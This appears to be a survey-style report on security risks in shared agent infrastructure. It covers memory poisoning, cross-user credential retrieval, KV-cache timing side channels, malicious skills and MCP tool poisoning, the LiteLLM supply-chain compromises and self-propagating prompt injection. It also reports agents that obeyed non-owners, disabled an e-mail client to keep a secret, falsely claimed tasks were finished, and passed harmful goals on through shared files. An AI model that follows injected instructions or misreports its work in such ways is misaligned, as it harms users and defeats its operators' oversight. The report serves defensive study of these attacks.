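Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false or malicious text into an agent's stored memory, where it affects later work. For example, during an ordinary task, an agent might read an e-mail in which a stranger claims that the agent's user wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a certain address. When the session ends, a memory program, often itself a language model, condenses the session into a few notes. One of them might be "The user wants invoices copied to this address", with no record that the claim came from a stranger.

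A week later the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The runtime searches the memory store for notes related to invoices and adds what it finds to the context. The model then follows what looks like the user's own preference. If the user's colleagues share the store, their agents can retrieve the same note when they search for invoices.

The summary makes the attack harder to notice because it turns an outside instruction into an apparent fact about the user. A filter for suspicious commands may find none in the finished note. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for stored material that summarisation has transformed and an agent later reuses.

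*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps of a memory attack separately on six models. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant. He could not see or edit the memory store and was absent from the later conversation. The researchers used one model to write and improve a reusable attack text and a second to criticise the failures. They then tried the text on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory.

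When the model managed its own memory, it stored false preferences and beliefs in 64.2 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8 percent with GPT-5.5. For false memories meant to change an agent's later actions, the range was wider, from 6.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0 percent with GPT-5.4. When a separate program managed the memory, the rates were lower for every model, but the program still stored 75.0 percent of the false preferences and beliefs with GPT-5.5.

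Whether the memory program retrieved a stored memory depended mainly on the topic of the request. It did so for 90 to 98 percent of related requests, but for only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Once a false memory was in the context of a related task, it changed the agent's actions in 60 to 89 percent of cases. With all steps combined, the attack changed actions in 3.0 to 66.0 percent of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5.0 percent of unrelated ones.

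The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 succeeded on each. This shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but the 96 percent success rate may not apply to attacks in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment.

### What happens over many tasks

A false memory can affect more than one later task. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker controlled one response from an outside source, normally in the first session, and did nothing afterwards. Each new session started with an empty context, so the poisoned text could affect it only through memory.

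The researchers compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna and 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, each within one field of work. A sequence counted as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. They also optimised the attack text for each memory system by giving another model a description of the system and feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Poison stored (% of sequences) | Poison retrieved (% of later tasks) | Sequences affected (%) | Sequences affected after optimisation (%) |
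|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, but the results varied widely. Graphiti keeps whole episodes, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it saved the malicious text word for word, but its search results left it out. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving anything, which probably explains why it stored the poison less often. A security test that checks only whether malicious text was stored would miss most of these differences.

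A malicious instruction in memory could also lead to more poisoned entries. An agent that retrieved and followed it might save a record of what it had done, and a later search could then return both. In A-MEM, about 40 percent of poisoned retrievals included such later material, rising to about 63 percent when the researchers optimised the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make a malicious instruction look like an established rule.

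In another experiment, the attack was weaker when the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, because the poison had to compete with many other notes. It never affected a later task with Letta, but it still affected 45.2 percent of the sequences with Memora. Those sequences had up to 60 tasks, and only 5.3 percent of individual tasks were affected. Whether that rate is low depends on the task, since misdirecting one payment in twenty would be serious.

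The attacker's assumed access matters a great deal when comparing such studies. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that Zombie Agents, an earlier web-based attack, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, so the features that make a memory useful also tend to make it more exposed.

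*Hidden in Memory* and *MemoryDojo* both studied memory that served a single user or agent, so their rates don't measure how often poison would pass from one user to another in a shared store. Pirch and colleagues tested a simple version of this. One user asked the agent to replace another user's secret in every file it could reach, and the victim later received the false value. The attack worked on three of the four agents, failing only on Nanobot. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

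### When shared memory returns someone else's password

A shared memory store can cause harm without an attacker. An agent may save Alice's airline password while helping her, retrieve it later while helping Bob, and change Alice's flight instead of his. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study called MemLeak that traces leaks between users to this kind of search across pooled memories.

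Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, built a store of 763 past logins from the 99 simulated users of AppWorld, a test environment with working accounts for shopping, e-mail and payments. In the main configuration, a search of this store returned another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps that a task needed. Agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the stored notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

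In a deliberately risky test, the researchers then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login, without naming the owner. Each of the seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in four to 15 of those runs. A heading presented the logins as the user's own, so the models were arguably following instructions. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to one with DeepSeek Flash and to none with Claude Sonnet 5.

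An ordinary test of whether the agent completed its task would miss some of this harm. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, DeepSeek Flash bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Shared files

A folder that several agents can write to raises much the same problem as a memory store. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined tools that run many agents at once to measure their performance. In the scoring code for one programming benchmark, two attempts at the same task wrote their results under different names but in the same workspace. A test showed that one attempt could overwrite the other's results because the file system did not keep them separate. A retail benchmark in the same comparison avoided the problem by loading fresh data for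 each attempt.

Agents can also use files as memory when an operator turns memory off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Isolation therefore has to cover every place where an agent can leave text, including places the product doesn't call memory.

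### What response times can reveal

Agents that share no memory or files may still share a model server. Before a model can produce the first token of an answer, the server has to process the whole prompt. It computes internal values for each token, which depend only on that token and the text before it. The server can store these values in a key-value cache and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves a lot of computation for agents, because their prompts often begin with the same long instructions.

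Servers commonly look up cached text by its content, not by the customer who sent it. A customer who gets an unusually quick response to some text can therefore infer from the timing alone, without reading the cache, that someone else has recently sent the same text. In a test with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

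How much this reveals depends on what the attacker already knows. Current versions of vLLM, a widely used model server, match text in blocks of 16 tokens by default. To reconstruct an unknown block of free text, an attacker would have to search about 10<sup>83</sup> possibilities. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for the transactions of a certain account in a certain month. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are at most 100 million possibilities. Checking one number takes a single request, so an attacker with a list of account numbers could find out which customers a bank's agent had recently dealt with.

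Addagada also summarises earlier attacks, including InputSnatch, which recovered the name of a disease from medical prompts in 62 percent of attempts. Another, EarlyBird, recovered every token from servers that matched one token at a time, an option that newer versions of vLLM no longer offer. The two figures aren't comparable because the InputSnatch attacker already knew the template.

KV-cache timing attacks look more reliable on a quiet test server than they would be on a busy one. They depend on uncached requests taking longer than cached ones. Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, probed a live vLLM server with and without artificial traffic. The uncached request was slower in 79 percent of paired probes without added traffic, but in only 63 percent with two extra streams of requests, where chance would be 50 percent.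 Further streams made no statistically detectable difference.

An attacker can compensate by repeating the probe. If each pair were right 63 percent of the time and the pairs were independent, a majority vote over nine would be right about 80 percent of the time, so Bakar doesn't treat heavy traffic as a defence. The risk also depends on how widely a provider shares its cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to test whether commercial services shared cached prompts within one user's account, within an organisation or among all customers. A cache that serves only one organisation can't expose its prompts to outsiders in this way, but it may still expose one department's prompts to another.

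### Using up a common budget

Suppose a company runs 20 agents on one account, and the model provider allows the account a million tokens a minute. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and uses nearly all of them, the other 19 have to wait or receive errors. The full allowance is available again within a minute of the loop ending. But if the account also has a monthly spending cap, the loop could use it up and stop every agent until someone raises the cap.

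An attacker could aim for the same result with a document that leads an agent into endless work. Li and colleagues classify this as denial of service, an old form of attack. They say agents lack resource limits because agent products treat the model as cooperative, whereas operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile. They did not measure an attack on a shared token budget, so their work doesn't show how easily one malicious document could exhaust a company's account.

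Security checks may draw on the same token budget as the agents. A model-based permission monitor like Claude Code's blocks actions when its own model call fails, so if a company ran out of tokens, its agents would probably stop rather than run unsupervised. That is safer, but an attacker who deliberately used up the tokens would still have achieved a denial of service.

### Defences and their costs

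Sharing usually saves work, so separating users gives up some of that saving. The table sets the main defences beside their costs.

| Defence | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each user | A search can't return another user's notes | Agents can't reuse what they learned while helping someone else |
| Owner's name in each login note | Misuse of other users' logins fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs | Three to five fewer successful tasks per model |
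| Marks around text from outside | With GPT-5.5, stored false preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8 to 4.6 percent | Extra text in the prompt, and weak protection on some models |
| Separate cache entries for each tenant | One tenant's probes can't match another's text | The server processes common text again for each tenant |
| Quota for each agent | One agent can't use up the whole budget | Idle capacity, and tasks that stop partway |

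Giving each user a separate memory is the most dependable of the memory defences because it doesn't rely on the model detecting a problem. Of the 54 arrangements that So and colleagues considered, all those that pooled users' notes still allowed other people's logins to be retrieved. But separation doesn't stop a stranger's e-mail from poisoning the memory of the user who receives it. It also prevents the sharing of lessons that could help everyone, such as how to complete a particular form. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise, ShareMem, which keeps reusable experience apart from personal preferences. This seems sensible, though an attacker could try to influence the program that sorts the notes.

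Provenance labels, which record where a note came from or whom it belongs to, are easier to implement but less reliable. In So and colleagues' tests, the label's position made a large difference. A sentence that began with the owner's name almost eliminated misuse. A tag at the end of the line reduced it from 28 runs to none with Grok 4.7, but only from 30 to 28 with gpt-oss-120b. Much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from the login system rather than from the model's guess. The researchers present labels as a second layer behind access rules.

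Marks around outside text have the same weakness, because they work only if the model follows them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the marks that worked so well with GPT-5.5 only reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 stored false preferences and beliefs from 99.4 to 69.6 percent. Optimised warnings in the instructions reduced the rate to 6.2 percent with Kimi-K2.6, but it rose to 64.6 percent when the attacker adapted the text to the defence. Models with these warnings still saved memories reliably when users asked them to, but an operator can't assume that the warnings will stop a determined attacker.

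To separate tenants' entries in a cache, the server adds a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, before it computes the label under which it stores a piece of text. Identical text from two tenants then gets different labels, so neither tenant can match the other's entries. vLLM offers this option. However, a tenant's first request can no longer reuse work done for other tenants, even on public instructions.

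Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins. From his timing measurements, he estimates a delay of 41.2 milliseconds for a prompt with 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private tokens, which would keep about 93 percent of the cache's benefit. With 1,500 common tokens, it would keep only about 63 percent. He tested the defence only in simulation. The operator must also place the salt correctly, because any private text before it would remain exposed. Salts don't protect caches that return stored answers to similar questions, which need a separate index for each tenant.

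SafeKV, another design, isolates only the entries it classifies as sensitive. According to Bakar's summary, it stopped more than 94 percent of attacks on average and reduced the added delay before the first token from 50.4 to 11.7 percent on one large model. Its protection depends on recognising sensitive text, and it might easily miss an account number with no obvious label.

Quotas need less judgement, but fixed shares are wasteful. If the company with 20 agents gave each of them 50,000 tokens a minute and only two were busy, 90 percent of its allowance would go unused. It could instead guarantee each agent a minimum and lend out the rest, but speeds would be less predictable. Taking turns, as under AIOS's round-robin rule, also adds fairly little overhead. A spending limit is harder to set well, because a legitimate long task can look the same as a runaway loop until the task finishes.

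## Tools, skills and model gateways used by many agents

Thousands of unrelated agents download the same skills, connect to the same MCP servers and send their model requests through the same gateway programs. Anyone who can change one of these components may affect every agent that uses it. Giving each agent a separate memory and budget doesn't protect it from software that its user chose to install.

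### From publication to execution

Suppose a developer writes a skill that turns photographs of receipts into an expense report. The skill consists of a SKILL.md file, which contains a few lines of metadata and instructions in plain English, and perhaps a short script for reading images. The developer publishes it on ClawHub, the main public registry for OpenClaw skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and no marketplace tied publications to verified identities. A user who installs the skill is therefore trusting a developer whose identity may not have been verified, as well as anyone else who can get into the developer's account.

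The registry lists the skill, runs scanners over it and shows how many people have downloaded it. The user relies on the registry to detect malware and show accurate download counts. Some registries do less. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied two registries that mainly index skills from public GitHub repositories, and neither enforced central vetting.

The user or her agent picks the skill from the search results and installs a copy on her machine. If the registry later removes the skill, her copy stays. When she asks for an expense report, the runtime loads the skill's instructions into the context alongside her request, and the agent acts on both with her permissions. She now also relies on the model to interpret the instructions sensibly and on the runtime to block harmful calls.

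An MCP server's code may run on someone else's computer. The agent's runtime puts the names and descriptions of the server's tools into the agent's context. Li and colleagues compare these servers to device drivers, because both add operations that a program can request. But a remote server's operator can change what an operation does without users installing anything, so they have to trust the operator every time their agent makes a call.

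### Why a skill is harder to review than a program

The expense skill might tell the agent to save the report "in the user's usual place for shared documents". The model might choose a private company folder for one user but a public folder for another, because her stored notes mention it, and so publish the card number in her report. A reviewer could read the whole skill and find nothing wrong, because the model chooses the folder only at run time.

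*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes what a skill contains, what the host allows it to do, and what happens when an agent uses it. A registry that reviews only the skill's files can't determine the other two. For example, the same skill could be harmless on a machine that blocks network access but dangerous on one that allows it.

Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in 157 malicious skills. Of these, 84.2 percent were in SKILL.md, the instruction file, and only 8.5 percent were in executable code, so a scanner that examined only the scripts would miss most of them. Not all of the flaws depend on subtle wording. The most common was downloading and running a remote script, and a scanner can look for such a command in a text file as well as in a program.

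### Four ways an extension can fail

A **malicious package** is harmful from the start. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection, math-calculator, did calculations but also connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine. Reviewing the package or checking its publisher might catch this.

A **legitimate package that someone later compromises** is harder to avoid, because its good reputation is genuine. The attacker steals a developer's credentials and publishes a harmful version under the package's real name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that most malware on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, instead arrives as new packages.

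A tool's description can contain malicious instructions even if its code is harmless. The description of an e-mail tool could include an instruction to pass every message to another tool first. Security researchers call this form of prompt injection tool poisoning. It takes effect through the list of available tools, so the agent may not need to call the poisoned tool.

Finally, **a different tool may take over a trusted name**. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examines MCP servers that change silently while keeping their names. An operator might run an honest server until enough people rely on it, then alter its behaviour. This requires no stolen password, and a review of the original server wouldn't cover its replacement.

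### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a large campaign, ClawHavoc, on 1 February. By 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how the attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The skills stole saved passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

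VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills that same month, according to Pirch and colleagues. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from ClawHavoc. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800, or roughly a fifth of the registry. The counts probably overlap, and a few prolific attackers account for most of the malicious skills. The counts are therefore good evidence that malware was easy to publish, but not a reliable way to estimate how often ordinary publishers are malicious.

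OpenClaw also has vulnerabilities of its own, which can affect users who have not installed any skills. By May 2026, the public catalogue listed more than 100 of them, of which five were critical and 41 were high severity.

The registry kept growing after February. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 skills in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July, although new listings had slowed sharply by May. Attacks also continued. In June CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, described a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that led developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

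*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that ClawHub's own signals labelled more than 30 percent of its skills as suspicious or malicious. Nearly all of these labels were for suspicion. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, VirusTotal flagged 4,643 skills as suspicious and 210 as malicious, while a scanner based on a language model flagged 22,862 as suspicious and one as malicious. A skill that legitimately manages passwords could easily look suspicious, so these later figures do not show that a third of ClawHub is malware.

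### How good are the measurements?

The more useful studies check some of their results by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) used an automated detector to search seven skill registries, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) used a different one to examine MCP servers. The table compares these two papers with two other studies of skills.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result | Check for errors |
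|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries | Pattern matching, test runs and human review | 157 malicious skills | 99.6 percent precision on a labelled set of 300 |
| *MalSkills* | Seven skill registries | Automated analysis | 620 flagged skills | Two reviewers confirmed 400 |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 skills on ClawHub | Comparison of three scanners | 24,148 skills with at least one flag | Two reviewers judged 180 skills |
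| *A First Look* | MCP servers listed on mcp.so | Automated analysis | 377 vulnerable servers | Four false positives among 41 checked |

Liu and colleagues used the strictest test. They first searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 helping to find instructions that a simple text search would miss. They then ran each of the 4,287 resulting candidates in a container that held fake credentials, and recorded its network connections and file access. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157, or 0.16 percent of the original sample. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

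That percentage is a lower bound and may be far too low. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About eight were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would imply about 80 among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 percent of those reviewed contained triggers that had not activated within the 60-second test. The researchers don't establish how many of these were malicious, but if a tenth of such cases across all 4,130 candidates were, the total would be more than triple the confirmed number.

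*MalSkills* shows that a detector can also overcount malicious skills. Its detector flagged 620 skills, but manual review found that more than a third were not malicious.

The evidence of careless programming in MCP servers is stronger than the evidence of malice. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found general security flaws in 7.2 percent and tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. *A First Look* identified only six suspicious tool descriptions on mcp.so, and four were demonstrations. One contained an instruction for the model to finish its current task and then call a tool that marks an e-mail as handled. The studies used different samples and detectors, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but tool poisoning with a real victim seems much rarer than the attention it receives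 suggests.

Registry listings are also a poor guide to what agents use. *Same Name, Different Server* cites a study of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) avoided this problem by testing servers that were running on the public internet in July 2026. He confirmed 640 production servers and tested 414, in which he found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8 percent did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. Some may have used another form of login or had nothing private to protect, so this isn't the share that an attacker could exploit. More worryingly, he counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls.

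Padilla also found that 41.6 percent of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. He takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but test servers and changes of address could also explain it. Whatever the cause, a security check on a server may soon be out of date.

### The attacks on LiteLLM

A model gateway is a program that forwards requests from many agents to model providers and returns the answers. It saves developers from writing separate code for each provider and lets a company track spending in one place. It also holds the keys to the company's accounts with those providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

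On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software and that had been compromised earlier. The malware collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed it. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and recorded more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's estimate of the exposure is probably better because it comes with a fuller timeline.

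LiteLLM tightened its release process afterwards, but a second attack succeeded in October. The timeline below follows the company's investigation, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The Docker times are from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM's team puts a master key for an experimental agent platform in a public repository. It notices the mistake but never revokes the key. |
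| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token with the owner's access to all of LiteLLM's code. He later obtains the tokens of two engineers. |
| Week of 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes a safeguard so that any two engineers can trigger and approve a release. |
| 21 October, 11:39 UTC | The attacker uses stolen tokens to publish malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI. Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, follow at 11:46. |
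| 21 October, about 13:20 UTC | PyPI quarantines the package. |
| 21 October, 14:20 UTC | The last affected Docker labels stop supplying the malicious image. |

According to early news reports, the attacker instead took the tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation. LiteLLM (2026) later withdrew some of its early statements as inaccurate and named its 23 October analysis as the authoritative version.

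The October package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM. It searched for cloud passwords and for the login files of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and it tried to read the gateway's database of provider keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

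Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's build servers may fetch the same package hundreds of times. Better evidence of how many organisations the March attack affected appeared in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. Neither figure measures how many organisations suffered further intrusions.

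A gateway can also harm many customers without an attacker. In July, a LiteLLM update stopped prompt caching from working properly for Claude Code users who reached the model through one of Amazon's services. The answers were still correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the fault. A fix took six days to appear.

### Signing

A digital signature lets a user check that a package comes from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. This check stops an attacker who replaces the file on its way to the user, but not one who controls the publisher's release process. By LiteLLM's account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October.

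IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German news report, describes the protections the company added after March, including signed images, a private release repository and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. The attacker still got the pipeline to build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. The build record for the Docker image kept the false name. A person would probably have missed the extra hyphen, but an installer that required an exact match might have rejected the image.

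In November LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key. That gives attackers one less secret to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack by itself, because the attacker used the legitimate pipeline to do the signing.

### Scanning

Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's three scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those with a definite concern that deserved human review. The scanner based on a language model flagged 61.1 percent of the marked skills, VirusTotal flagged 25.1 percent, and a scanner that looks for fixed patterns in the files flagged 21.7 percent. The reviewers would still have marked about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner flagged.

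These rates come from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers also counted problems other than malice, so VirusTotal might have done better on malware alone. But *MalSkills* looked for malicious skills and found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already used scanners.

Better scanners would find more, but they would still have to predict what a model will do with an instruction. Running the skill first gives stronger evidence, but only for the situations tested. The many inactive triggers reported by Liu and colleagues show that a one-minute run can establish little. Scanners also need to be secured. LiteLLM used Trivy to protect its releases, and attackers got in through Trivy in March.

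### Pinning versions

A developer can pin a package so that the installer always fetches one chosen version instead of the newest. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned, and these received the malicious version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its dependencies were pinned, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). To be reliably protected, the developer should also record a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents, because a version number doesn't prove that the file is unchanged.

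Pinning a version also delays security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let outsiders reach a gateway's management functions without logging in, and told users to upgrade to version 1.84.0 or later. A company that had stayed on 1.83.0, the clean release after the March attack, would have avoided October's malware but missed this fix.

A compromise between the two is to wait a few days before installing any new release. A three-day delay would have avoided all the malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI quarantined each within hours. PyPI recommends such delays but warns that urgent security fixes need an exception, which two common update tools already make by default. An attacker might exploit that exception by passing off a malicious release as a security fix. Delays also work less well if everyone uses them. Thirteen user reports helped PyPI respond in March, and some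 of those users might not have noticed anything if they had delayed installing the release.

Pinning offers less protection when an MCP server is remote. An agent's runtime could record the tool descriptions and ask the user to approve any change, which would expose some poisoned descriptions. But the operator could change the server's code without changing the descriptions, and the runtime would have no code file to compare.

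### Declared permissions

A skill's metadata can declare what it needs, such as network access or permission to run shell commands, but authors rarely declare these needs. When Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for signs of twelve kinds of privilege, only 450 of 153,986 matches came from declarations. The rest came from the skills' text, such as a web address or a block of shell commands. Such text is a rough signal, since a skill may mention a web address without needing to visit it.

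Even a complete declaration protects users only if the runtime enforces it. If the runtime had blocked math-calculator from using the network, the skill could not have connected to the attacker's server. The expense skill is harder to restrict because it needs to read receipts and upload a report. With those two permissions, it can leak the receipts to a stranger unless the runtime also limits where the skill can upload data.

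Enforcement also requires the runtime to identify which skill is responsible for a tool call. If the calculator and the expense skill are both in the model's context, a request to upload a file doesn't reliably show which skill's instructions prompted it. The runtime could allow any action permitted to either skill, but that would give the calculator the expense skill's network access. Running each skill in a separate agent would keep the permissions apart, but it would require extra model calls and passing the user's data between agents.

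## Communication between agents

Agents that split a job have to pass work to each other, and each message could mislead the agent that receives it. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price quote. The reply enters the purchasing agent's context as text, just as a web page would, and it could contain a prompt injection even if the supplier is honest.

A channel is any means by which one agent's output can reach another agent's context. Direct messages and public message boards are channels. A shared document is also a channel, because one agent can leave a comment that another reads later. The same is true of a discovery directory, where agents look up other agents and read descriptions of what they offer, so whoever writes a description can add text to the reader's context.

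Agents can communicate through systems that nobody intended as channels. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used an internal store of software packages as a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. An operator who lists only the intended channels may therefore miss important ones.

### What a signed message proves

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file with its name, skills, address and accepted login methods. Another agent's runtime reads the card, logs in over an encrypted connection and sends a task. A2A uses the login methods of ordinary web services. A publisher can sign its card so that readers can detect changes.

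Suppose the supplier's agent sends a message that the supplier has a new bank account. If every check passes, the purchasing firm knows that the message came through the supplier's login and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't know whether the account number is right. A fraudster may have used an e-mail to trick the supplier's agent into sending a false number through the genuine login.

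Authentication also doesn't show that the sender has the right to give a particular instruction. The supplier can set its own prices, but it has no authority over the purchasing firm's payments. The firm therefore has to confirm the account number independently, for example by calling a phone number it already had, and check the requested payment against its own rules.

### Prompts that copy themselves

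A self-propagating prompt is an injected instruction that makes an agent pass it on. For it to spread, an agent must read and follow untrusted text, reproduce that text in its output, and be able to send the output to other agents that will do the same. Blocking any of these steps stops the spread. For example, an assistant might read strangers' e-mails and copy malicious text into a draft reply, but the text goes no further if a person notices it before sending the reply.

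An early demonstration was Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published in March 2024 and named after the Morris worm of 1988. Their test e-mail assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. Once a malicious e-mail was in the store, an assistant could retrieve it and copy its instructions into a reply, which carried them into the recipient's store. The researchers tested the attack on three models and used it to send spam and leak personal data.

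Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari described Prompt Infection, in which a malicious prompt spreads among agents working together in one system. An agent that reads outside documents but has no dangerous tools could pass the prompt to an agent that has them. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling messages from other agents so that the receiving model can tell them apart from the user's instructions, and recommended combining this with other safeguards.

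Both demonstrations took place in test systems with models from 2024. They show that a prompt can complete the cycle, but they are weak evidence of how often today's agents would pass one on. Whether an outbreak dies out also depends on how many others each compromised agent goes on to compromise.

### Six agents on two chat servers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents in a more realistic setting. They ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with its own storage. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The agents had e-mail accounts and unrestricted shell access, and they could edit their own standing instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

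The paper describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were deceived by someone posing as an owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In one case, an agent that had no tool for deleting e-mails disabled its whole e-mail client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they hadn't. An agent that relies on such a report can make mistakes even when there is no attacker.

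Five other cases ended better. In one, the researchers tried to spread a prompt injection by broadcasting it to the agents, which identified it as a violation of their policies. In another, someone asked to browse the agents' configuration files, and the agents defended against the suspicious request by coordinating with each other.

The study shows that these failures can happen, since one example of each is enough to establish that. It doesn't give failure rates, because the researchers chose their targets and changed tactics as they went. It also reveals little about how agents interact without human involvement, because humans started most of the actions and the agents rarely worked independently, even when told to. The scheduling functions that were supposed to wake them often failed.

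### Agent failures and website failures

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents were active or how many people controlled them.

In February 2026 the security firm Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had let outsiders read Moltbook agents' login tokens and private messages, and change posts. The flaw is evidence of careless web development, not of how agents behave. It would have been just as serious on a site for people, and the remedy was to configure the database properly.

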